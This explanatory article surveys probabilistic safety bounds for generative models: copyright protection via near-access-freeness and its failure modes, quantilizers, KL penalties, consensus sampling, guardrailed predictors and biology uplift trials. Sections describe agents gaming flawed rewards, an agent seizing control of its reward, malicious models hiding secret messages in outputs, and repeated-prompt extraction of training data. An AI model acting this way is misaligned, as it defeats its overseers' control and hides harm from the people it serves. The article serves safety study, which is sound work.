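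Even with a factor of $2^{500}$, an exact copy can remain extremely unlikely. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce one particular image, pixel for pixel, with a probability of around $2^{-7680}$. Multiplying this by $2^{500}$ gives an upper limit below $2^{-7000}$. The estimate covers only exact copies, but a court can also find infringement in an image that differs in many pixels. The probability of producing any such image is much harder to estimate.

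They also trained pairs of small language models on separate parts of a web-text collection and combined each pair's predictions one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. For the larger pair, with 350 million parameters each, the prediction loss fell from 3.2 to 3.16. Averaged over ordinary text, $k$ per token was about 7% of the uncertainty about the next token. If it also stayed that low throughout a memorised passage, the probability of reciting the passage would shrink rapidly with its length, but the experiment didn't test whether the combined models would recite anything.

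### Whether the comparison helps in court

Vyas and colleagues leave open whether a court would accept NAF as a defence. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that it would not, because someone who copies a work cannot excuse it by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Similarly, Alice cannot excuse robbing Bob by showing that Eve was about to rob him. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees that the legal defence fails, because if an output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the model did have access to that work, however unlikely the output was.

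In *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, Chiba-Okabe (2024) explains why a condition that helps a developer may do little for a defendant. A developer wants to know in advance how often a model will infringe, and it will rarely do so if $k$ is small and the safe model rarely copies. A judge can compare the one output in dispute directly with the original, and their similarity doesn't depend on how rare such outputs are.

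NAF can still affect what a judge infers about access. Normally, a striking resemblance is evidence that the defendant had the original. Suppose that other evidence gives a probability $\delta$ that the model trained on the work, and that training on it can raise the probability of any output by at most a factor $F$. Bayes' rule then limits the probability of access, after the judge has seen the resemblance, to

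$$\frac{F\delta}{1 + \delta(F - 1)}$$

With an $F$ of 2 and a $\delta$ of 10%, the limit on the probability of access is 18%, so even a perfect copy could not persuade the judge that access was more likely than not, the usual standard in civil cases. Chiba-Okabe finds this ethically questionable because it makes a developer's training data harder to discover. If records already make access 95% likely, the limit is 97% and NAF barely protects the defendant.

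### How a model can satisfy NAF and still copy

Cohen proves that NAF does not reliably stop copying, and gives a construction for each of two gaps in the definition. The legal objections would matter less if NAF did reliably stop copying.

The first uses a prompt that depends on the training data. Copyright protects the wording of a book but not its ideas, so a user may describe a book's themes. A badly designed training method could build an index from descriptions to full texts, so that the model returns a text when a prompt matches its description. Under the construction that splits the data in two, one model has the book in its index and returns it with certainty. The other was trained without the book and gives its exact text a probability of, say, $2^{-1000}$. For every other text, the smaller of the two probabilities is zero, because the model with the book never returns anything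 else. The book is the only output left, so rescaling raises its probability from $2^{-1000}$ to 1.

This is consistent with the theorem. The distance between the models on this prompt is $1 - 2^{-1000}$, so $k$ is 1,000 bits and the theorem's bound is $2^{1000} \times 2^{-1000} = 1$. The construction produces a separate $k$ for each prompt and does not guarantee that it is small on the prompts that matter. Cohen's example of such a prompt is a summary of the message of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, which a user could write without having read the book.

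Fixing one small $k$ for all prompts closes this gap but leaves the second, which is repetition. The bound applies to one answer at a time. If a user sends 20 prompts and each answer has an allowance of 1 bit, the probability of any particular series of answers satisfies

$$\prod_{i=1}^{20} p(y_i \mid x_i) \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{20} 2\, s_C(y_i \mid x_i) = 2^{20} \prod_{i=1}^{20} s_C(y_i \mid x_i)$$

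The allowances add up to 20 bits, a factor of 1,048,576. The model being compared could therefore always give a series of answers that the safe model would give once in a million attempts.

Cohen builds a model that uses the whole allowance. The safe model it is compared with ignores the prompt and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. With an allowance of 1 bit, the real model can answer prompt 1 with the first binary digit of the training data, prompt 2 with the second, and so on, because 1 bit allows it to double the probability of each correct digit from a half to 1. A user who sends enough prompts can recover the entire training set. Reducing the allowance only slows this down. At 0.1 bits, the model can give the correct digit about 54% of the time, so the user repeats each prompt and takes the majority answer. About 7,000 repetitions per digit are enough to recover a million digits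 with 99% confidence.

Nobody would train such a model on purpose, and Cohen accepts that NAF may still protect users in many ordinary settings. There is some evidence that more realistic models also leak. Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi attacked an image generator protected by a version of CP-$k$ by sending the same prompt many times and keeping the closest match to a target image. Cohen reports that this raised their success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the image's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when they optimised the prompt. The filter they attacked accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed $k$, so the original theorem does not directly apply. They also knew the target image, which an innocent user would not. But the prompts were only a few words long and contained nothing copyrightable.

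### The blameless user in a clean room

Cohen calls a training method *tainted* if one fixed procedure, given only the ideas of a work, can use the method's models to extract copyrighted text from any training set. The user cannot then be at fault, because a single procedure cannot contain the wording of every possible work. Cohen argues that any definition of copyright protection should rule out tainted methods, but NAF allows them.

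His replacement compares what people do with a model rather than single outputs. The idea comes from reverse engineering. A company that wants to make a compatible product can give a team the specifications without letting them see the original. If the team's design resembles the original, the team cannot have copied it.

In Cohen's version, one imagines deleting a work $c$ from the training data along with everything that *stems from* it, such as copies, translations and parodies. The developer trains a new model on what is left, and the same user works with it in the same way. The user may send any number of prompts, edit the answers, and know $c$ well from elsewhere. The user is *$\beta$-blameless* if, for every such $c$, the finished work has a probability of at most $\beta$ of being substantially similar to $c$ or to any other copyrighted work absent from the data. A training method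 gives *clean-room protection* if every $\beta$-blameless user has a probability of at most $\kappa$ of copying any copyrighted work when using the real model. (This depends on both numbers, so Cohen calls the method $(\kappa, \beta)$-clean.)

For a training method that meets this standard, Cohen turns to *differential privacy*, a technique for protecting personal data. A differentially private method adds random noise during training, so that no single item has much influence on the result. Formally, if two datasets differ by one item, then for any set of possible models $S$,

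$$\Pr[\text{Train}(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\text{Train}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The differential privacy inequality resembles the NAF inequality, but it restricts the model itself, whereas NAF restricts only the model's outputs. As Vyas and colleagues point out, a model whose parameters contained the entire training set could satisfy NAF if it never output any of that data, but it could not be differentially private. Differential privacy also covers repeated prompts, because its guarantee applies to anything a user does with the model, however many prompts they send.

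The privacy condition also requires that neither dataset make any result much more likely than the other does, whereas NAF sets only an upper limit on the probability of each output. Suppose two models each trained on an image that the other never saw, and each reproduces its own image once in a thousand outputs and the other's once in a million. The underlying training method is far from private, because training on an image made it a thousand times more likely to appear. But if the models agree on everything else, $d$ is only about 0.001, and the combined model produces each image about once in a million outputs. NAF therefore needs no added noise, which usually makes it easier to achieve.

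Cohen proves that differential privacy gives clean-room protection if the training data are *golden*, meaning that no more than one item stems from any copyrighted work. Deleting a work then changes at most one item, so its removal can change the probability of copying it by only a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus $\delta$. Adding this up over all $N$ copyrighted works represented in the data gives

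$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\,\beta + N\delta$$

Cohen imagines a dataset with 200,000 copyrighted works and an $\varepsilon$ of 5. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying. Ignoring $\delta$, the formula then requires a $\beta$ of about 3 in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million, which is about 300 times too large. A bestselling novelist who will accept only a one-in-a-billion risk needs a $\beta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-17}$. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a million, the formula gives a $\kappa$ of about 30, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The value of $\delta$ must also be far below 1 in 200,000, or the last term alone exceeds 1. Cohen expects the bound could be much tighter with further assumptions, because a user writing about one subject is in no danger of copying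 most of the works in the data.

The assumptions are also hard to meet. Deciding whether two items stem from the same work requires legal judgement and knowledge of works outside the dataset. Cohen thinks this is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for the data behind a large general model. So the result is more useful for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller collection.

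Nobody, not even the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, only a conviction that they do so every day. He therefore proposes a compensation rule that doesn't depend on whether the user is blameless. The provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can examine to settle the matter in court.

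### Testing what the model retains

Some legal scholars argue that a trained model is itself a copy of a protected work if someone can reconstruct the work from it. In *The Access–Similarity Lens* (2026), Saha, Huang and colleagues turn this view into two tests. In the first, a coin toss decides whether a model trains on the disputed material, and the copyright owner has to tell whether it did. In the second, the owner tries to reconstruct the work from the model and limited prior information, such as a caption. A developer who claims to be protected is claiming that no opponent can succeed beyond a certain limit, so a single attack that exceeds the limit refutes the claim.

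They prove that NAF can fail both tests. For any fixed $k$, however small, some training method produces a model that satisfies NAF but lets an opponent detect and reconstruct a specific work almost every time. Like Cohen's proof, theirs relies on many prompts that each leak a little, and it shows only that such a training method exists.

Their experiments used less artificial models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematical abstracts and story prompts, and the image generator Stable Diffusion on two sets of captioned pictures. CP-$k$ barely reduced the success of either attack, even when it rejected more drafts, while differentially private training reduced both substantially. The comparison is slightly unfair to CP-$k$, which limits only what a model produces, not what it retains.

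Private training reduced quality somewhat. With an $\varepsilon$ of 5, an AI judge's fluency score for the stories fell from 3.86 to 3.58, and a standard measure of image quality for the Pokémon pictures fell from 0.812 to 0.729. With an $\varepsilon$ of 50, the fluency score was 3.87, so there was no loss of fluency. But an $\varepsilon$ of 50 permits a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. Any protection at that setting has been shown only by experiment, against the attacks that Saha and colleagues tried.

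### Newer methods and what they cost

Allowances also add up within a single answer, because a language model produces it one token at a time. Suppose a model that has memorised a passage gives its next word a probability of 0.99, while a model that never had the passage gives it 0.3. The combined model takes the smaller probability for each word, which is 0.3 for the memorised word and at most 0.01 for all the others together. After rescaling, it chooses the memorised word at least about 97% of the time. This uses about 1.7 bits of the allowance, so a hundred such words would use about 170. Applying the original construction to whole answers would suppress the passage, but there are far too many possible answers to compute this.

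*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with CP-Fuse, which also combines two models trained on separate works but keeps a running total of how predictable the text has been under each. At each token, it gives less weight to the model with the higher total. If one model starts to reproduce a memorised passage, its influence shrinks until the text is about equally likely under both. An earlier paper on the method, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), found that the token-by-token version of the original construction reproduced substantially more memorised text than CP-Fuse.

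Abad and colleagues trained each model on the same 3,000 examples 50 times to make copying as likely as possible. In the worst 5% of cases, these models reproduced an average of 1,100 to 1,600 consecutive characters, depending on the dataset. CP-Fuse reduced copying by a factor of more than 25 and maintained the quality of text and code. However, the developer must still be able to separate the copyrighted works into two groups with no overlap, which was easy in the experiments because every example counted as its own work.

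Anchored Decoding, a method from He et al., avoids splitting the data. It pairs a strong model trained on all kinds of text with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The small model serves as the safe model for every copyrighted work. At each token, the method mixes the two models' probabilities to get as close as possible to the strong model without exceeding an allowance of KL divergence from the safe model. It carries unused allowance forward, and it starts with a smaller allowance if the prompt looks like text the strong model has memorized. Copying tends to begin early in an answer, so the smaller allowance keeps the output closer to the safe model when the risk is highest.

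They tested it on passages from 16 copyrighted novels and measured how far it closed the gap in copying between the strong and safe models. The table compares the best results of several methods that closed at least 75% of the gap, for Llama 3.1 70B paired with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. Factual accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that a web search supported, and fluency is an AI judge's score out of 5.

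| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 | – |
| Blocking exact phrases from a list (MemFree) | 0.37 | 3.18 | None |
| Penalising words that a retrieved source favours (RCAD) | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0 times |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3 times |
| Taking common words from the small model (TokenSwap) | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3 times |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1 times |

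CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage here because it was designed for two equally capable models. A better safe model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 4.1 for fluency and 0.16 for factual accuracy on its own. Anchored Decoding raised fluency only slightly, to 4.23, but raised factual accuracy to 0.52. Much of what it takes from the strong model is therefore factual knowledge, which copyright does not protect.

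These results are better than the formal guarantee alone would suggest. An allowance of 1 bit per token gives a 200-token answer 200 bits in total. If the safe model would produce a certain 200-token passage with probability $2^{-600}$, a limit of 200 bits on the KL divergence would still let the combined model recite it in about a third of its answers. In practice, rationing the allowance token by token makes such recitation much harder. When He and colleagues made the whole allowance available from the start instead, the trade-off between copying and quality got worse.

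The guarantee also resets with each prompt, so Cohen's objection about repetition still applies. And it depends on the safe model being free of copyrighted text, which an open licence does not ensure, because an openly licensed essay may quote a novel at length. Cohen warns that even properly licensed adaptations in the training data can lead a model to copy the original without permission. The measure of copying that He and colleagues use would not reveal such copying, since it treats whatever the safe model copies as the best achievable result.

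## Can the same kind of guarantee cover other harms?

The $2^k$ inequality behind near-access-freeness holds for any set of outputs, so a developer could also use it to limit malicious code or dangerous advice. It requires a reference model that rarely causes the harm and a cap on how much more likely the harm can become. Copying is unusually easy to cover because an accidental match is so improbable that even a thousandfold increase hardly matters. Other harms are rarely that improbable. Researchers have still proposed guarantees of this form for AI agents that pursue goals and for groups of models that may include a malicious one.

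### Choosing from the best few per cent

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can do great damage if the score leaves out something its designers care about. For example, an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid crashing it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Jessica Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*. The designer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. If $q$ is 1, it imitates people. As $q$ shrinks, it comes closer to taking the best-scoring action that a person might take.

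Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's probability. The quantilizer drops the actions below its cut-off and divides the other probabilities by $q$ so that they add up to 1 again. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. If each action has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]}{q}$$

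With a base cost of 0.001 and a $q$ of 0.01, the expected cost is at most 0.1.

To see where that limit comes from, suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, ten of which lead to disaster. The base risk is 0.001. An agent that picks at random from the top 1% ($q = 0.01$) chooses among 100 plans. In the worst case, these include all ten disastrous plans, so the risk is 0.1. If the designer lowers $q$ to 0.001, only ten plans remain and all of them could be disastrous, so the bound is useless. An agent that always takes the best plan might also choose a disastrous one every time.

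Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other rule has a better guarantee when the hidden costs are unknown. If a rule raises any action's probability to more than $1/q$ times its base probability, that action might carry the whole hidden cost. Rules that settle on one action have no guarantee when there are very many actions, even if they also reward resembling people, because each action has a base probability near zero.

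Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on assuming that hidden damage is never negative. Suppose a tenth of people's actions do 9 units of hidden damage and the rest bring 1 unit of hidden benefit, so the average damage is zero. If the damaging tenth has the highest scores, a quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.1 chooses only from that tenth and does 9 units of damage. If hidden benefits and damage can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

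Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and with agents trained to maximise a flawed score in three simple games. The maximisers all exploited the flaw. A simulated hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward leaned until it fell over, and a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every game, but they clearly beat imitation only with the robot, where the best quantilizer copied the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The guarantee covered only pinball, so the experiments are weak evidence for the theory.

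Repetition weakens the bound, as it does for near-access-freeness. If an agent chooses from the top 1% at each of three steps, a particular series of three actions can become a million times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on the base distribution.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models have used a softer restraint. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, receives a score (or *reward*) for each, and adjusts its *policy*, meaning its probabilities of choosing each action, to earn more. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers can subtract a penalty based on its KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage:

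$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{reward}] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy with a finite divergence from the reference policy can't take any action that the reference policy never takes. The protection is much weaker against actions that the reference policy takes rarely. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster with probability 0.001. A limit of 1 bit on the maximum divergence would keep the new probability at or below 0.002. With a limit of 1 bit on the KL divergence, it could reach about 16.5%. With a limit of 10 bits on the KL divergence, the disaster could become certain.

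In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify a further problem, which is that developers would like to keep an agent close to people they trust but only have a model that imitates those people. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who proposed clean-room protection.) Suppose a trusted engineer would never delete her company's backups, and a model that imitates her deletes them with probability 0.001. By the usual measure this is an excellent imitation, since her divergence from the model is only about 0.0014 bits. An agent that copies the model exactly has no divergence from it, but its divergence from the engineer is infinite because it sometimes does what she never would. If the agent is allowed 1 bit of divergence from the model and gains from deleting the backups, it could delete them about one time in six.

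Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator has this problem. Their imitator includes every hypothesis about people that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts single-minded pursuit of reward. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Past data can't change this ratio, because the two have predicted everything so far equally well. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the twin some weight, so an agent can permanently switch to pursuing reward for a one-off penalty of roughly 20 bits.

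This is dangerous if the surest way to get maximum reward is to seize control of the reward, which Cohen and colleagues consider fairly plausible for a capable agent. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

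They also trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher who earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. Each agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When the teacher said nothing, the student tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agents learned to use most of their budget early on to establish this silence, after which continuing it used little more. When another AI model compared the conversations, it chose the original model's over the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

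A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data repeatedly met a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agents stayed within their budget relative to the model but strayed further from the people it imitates. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small average divergence per token is not reassuring.

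The experiment supports the part of the argument that says an imitator gives simple patterns some probability, so an agent can adopt them without diverging much from the imitator. It doesn't show that the most rewarding policies are usually simple, and the only harm it tested was a teacher being rude. The experiment also involved few agents, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn enough reward.

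Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign deleting the backups probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0, the imitator assigns it 0. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would, so any KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. The ideal version cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a handful of trained models as a substitute when a catastrophe is possible.

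### Answering only where models agree

Taking the lowest probability can also protect against a model that someone has deliberately made unsafe. Such a model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security flaw in a long program, so that inspecting the output provably cannot detect it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead check how probable the output is under other models. If only one model was at all likely to produce a picture, the picture is suspicious even if it looks innocent.

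Their algorithm takes $n$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, it goes through these steps:

1. Pick a model at random and let it draft an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $n$ models would give that exact answer.
3. Accept the draft with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest figures divided by the average of all $n$.
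4. After a rejection, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and $s$ is 2. If the models give an ordinary draft probabilities of 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005, the average of the two lowest is 0.0035 and the average of all three is 0.004, so the algorithm accepts the draft 87.5% of the time. If a malicious model gives its own draft a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it one in a billion, the chance of acceptance is one in 100 million.

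The risk bound follows from step 3. In any one round, the probability of drafting and accepting a given answer $y$ is the average of all $n$ probabilities times the acceptance ratio. The average of all $n$ cancels, leaving the average of the $s$ lowest. This can't exceed the average over any particular group of $s$ models, including the safest ones. Adding up over all unsafe answers $U$, and over at most $R$ rounds, gives

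$$\Pr[\text{unsafe answer}] \;\le\; R \times \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(U)$$

where $S$ is the group of the $s$ safest models. If the two safest models each have a risk of one in a million and $R$ is 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. Nobody has to write down which answers are unsafe, because the bound holds for every possible set $U$.

The bound on risk holds even if the safe models have nothing in common, but then the algorithm may never answer. The *overlap* of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance that the algorithm abstains after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. This is 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for fifty, but fifty rounds also permit fifty times the risk of one round. Two safe models may each write a good essay and have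 almost no chance of writing the same one, so their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for short, tightly specified answers, such as "yes", "no" or a chemical formula.

A different failure occurs when fewer than $s$ models are safe. If $s$ is 2 but only one of three models is safe, the two unsafe ones can agree on a harmful answer, and the algorithm may accept it. The safest pair includes an unsafe model whose risk may be close to 1, so the bound can be about $R/2$, which has no effect once $R$ is 2 or more. Setting $s$ to 1 restores the guarantee, but then a single malicious model can force the algorithm to abstain by never agreeing with the others. To guarantee both safety and regular answers, more than half of the models must be safe, and the safe models' answers must overlap.

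Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 prompts for pictures. Two sources were ordinary runs of the same image generator, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. With $s$ set to 2, the algorithm never returned an unsafe picture. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. These figures are close to the formula's predictions for this set-up, 50% for one round and 6% for four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, and therefore overlapped completely, and the malicious source was not designed to imitate them.

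A malicious model can still leak some information by influencing which draft the algorithm accepts. Kalai and colleagues prove that the leak is at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per answer. With $R = 4$ rounds that is about 2.3 bits, so leaking the 67-bit card number would take at least 29 answers. As with near-access-freeness, the guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so leaks can add up across prompts.

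*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. It keeps the rejected drafts, and if every round fails, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the drafts that came closest to acceptance, which the original algorithm would have withheld.

### Measuring harm against silence

If a system can always abstain, silence can itself serve as the baseline. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use it this way in their design for an AI system that predicts things but has no goals of its own. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the predictor how probable some specified harm $H$ is if the answer goes out, and how probable it is if the system says nothing. It compares the two in *log-odds*:

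$$\text{rise} = \operatorname{logit} \Pr(H \mid \text{answer}) - \operatorname{logit} \Pr(H \mid \text{no answer}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The guardrail withholds an answer if the rise in log-odds reaches a limit $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ set to 0.69, it withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm. For rare harms, this is almost the same as doubling the probability, for example from 0.1% to 0.2%. Log-odds also avoid the problem that probability ratios have near 100%, because doubling the odds can never take a probability past 100%. It raises a probability of 30% to 46%. However, the same $\alpha$ applies to both examples, although the probability rises by 0.1 percentage points in the first and 16 in the second. Because $\alpha$ limits only the rise, it does not cap the total risk, which may already be high when the system says nothing.

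A second limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, applies to the whole deployment. It compares the probability of harm when the guarded system runs normally with the probability if it had never answered anything. This is necessary because small increases add up. If each of a thousand answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, every one could pass the guardrail, but together they could add 10 to the log-odds. That would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million harm into a 2% one. The two limits resemble the two inaction baselines for side effects. If the guardrail takes past answers into account, their harm becomes part of the baseline for the next answer, while the deployment limit compares everything with inaction from the start. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing $A_{\text{safe}}$ among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

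A guardrail is only as good as the predictions it uses, and a predictor could cause harm by underestimating it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its guarded deployment would exceed $A_{\text{safe}}$. They prove that

$$\Pr[\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}] \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. So this theorem also uses a reference, the predictors before training, and limits the factor by which harm can rise. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

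Neither number can be calculated in practice, so the case rests on arguments that both are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues consider a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 people only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 mistakes would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and independence is doubtful because a predictor that misjudges one manipulative message will probably misjudge similar ones. For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they argue that training gives dangerous predictors no advantage if it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

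The guarantee also depends on several other assumptions:

- The designers have chosen the right harm to watch for.
- The data contain enough information for an ideal predictor to recognise the danger, and that predictor's own guarded deployment would stay within $A_{\text{safe}}$.
- The harm requires many coordinated mistakes, or very large ones, so a single ordinary error could not cause it.
- Saying nothing is the cautious choice. This would be false for a system that warns of gas leaks, just as doing nothing is a terrible default for the driver of a moving car.

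Misuse by people, honest mistakes, and agents that developers build on top of the predictor all fall outside the argument.

### If the reference is unsafe

The table shows the highest probability of harm that each bound allows for a single choice or answer, at three levels of risk in the reference. The guardrail figures apply if the predictor's estimates are correct.

| Rule | Reference risk of one in a million | Reference risk of 0.1% | Reference risk of 20% |
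|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.01 | 0.01% | 10% | 100% |
| KL divergence of at most 1 bit | 6.8% | 16.5% | 75% |
| Consensus sampling with four rounds | 0.0004% | 0.4% | 80% |
| Guardrail that lets the odds of harm double | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 33% |

In the last column, every rule permits a very dangerous system because the reference was already unsafe, although the mathematics is still valid. Even a carefully chosen reference can be unsafe. People sometimes do terrible things, so a policy that imitates them has some probability of doing the same. Random choice is not a neutral alternative either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution in its study of decision rules that tend to seek power. Separately developed models can also share a weakness. Kalai and colleagues point out that some *jailbreaks*,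 prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many models, and consensus sampling gives little protection when all the models would comply.

Turning any of these factors into a limit on harm requires knowing the reference's absolute risk. For copying, the length of a passage gives a rough idea of how unlikely an accidental match is. For most other harms, developers would have to test the reference. Showing with 95% confidence that its risk is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials with no failures, and the testers have to be able to recognise a failure. Inspecting the outputs won't reveal hidden messages of the kind that consensus sampling is meant to stop.

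## What have trials found when people with AI are compared with people without it?

If the danger is that a model will help someone do harm, researchers can observe the baseline instead of calculating it. In an *uplift trial*, they give the model to some volunteers and see how the others perform without it. Much of this work concerns biology and uses harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

### How an uplift trial works

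A trial needs volunteers who resemble the people it is about, such as amateurs. The trial then randomly assigns each volunteer to one of two groups, or *arms*. The treatment arm gets the model, while the control arm does the same work with only the baseline tools, usually an internet connection. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined than people who don't, and random assignment spreads such differences over both arms, apart from chance imbalances.

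Afterwards the researchers count successes, ideally without knowing which arm each piece of work came from. The estimated uplift is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{\text{successes in the treatment arm}}{\text{people in the treatment arm}} - \frac{\text{successes in the control arm}}{\text{people in the control arm}}$$

Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, but a trial with another 200 volunteers would probably give a different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated so that about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from roughly −2 to 22 points, so even a trial with 200 volunteers would not establish whether the model helps.

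The group given a model includes people who ignored it or used it badly, so a trial estimates the average effect of *access* to the model. That estimate is useful for deciding whether to release the model to the public, but it is less informative about what a skilled and determined user could do with it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial described here ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The funders included the Frontier Model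 Forum, an industry body, which commented on the design but had no authority over it.

Nobody taught the participants any biology. They received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The models ran without safety classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests, so these cannot explain the results.

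The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The cell, DNA and virus tasks together model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main outcome would be the share of people who completed all three. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm of the trial each one came from.

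| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
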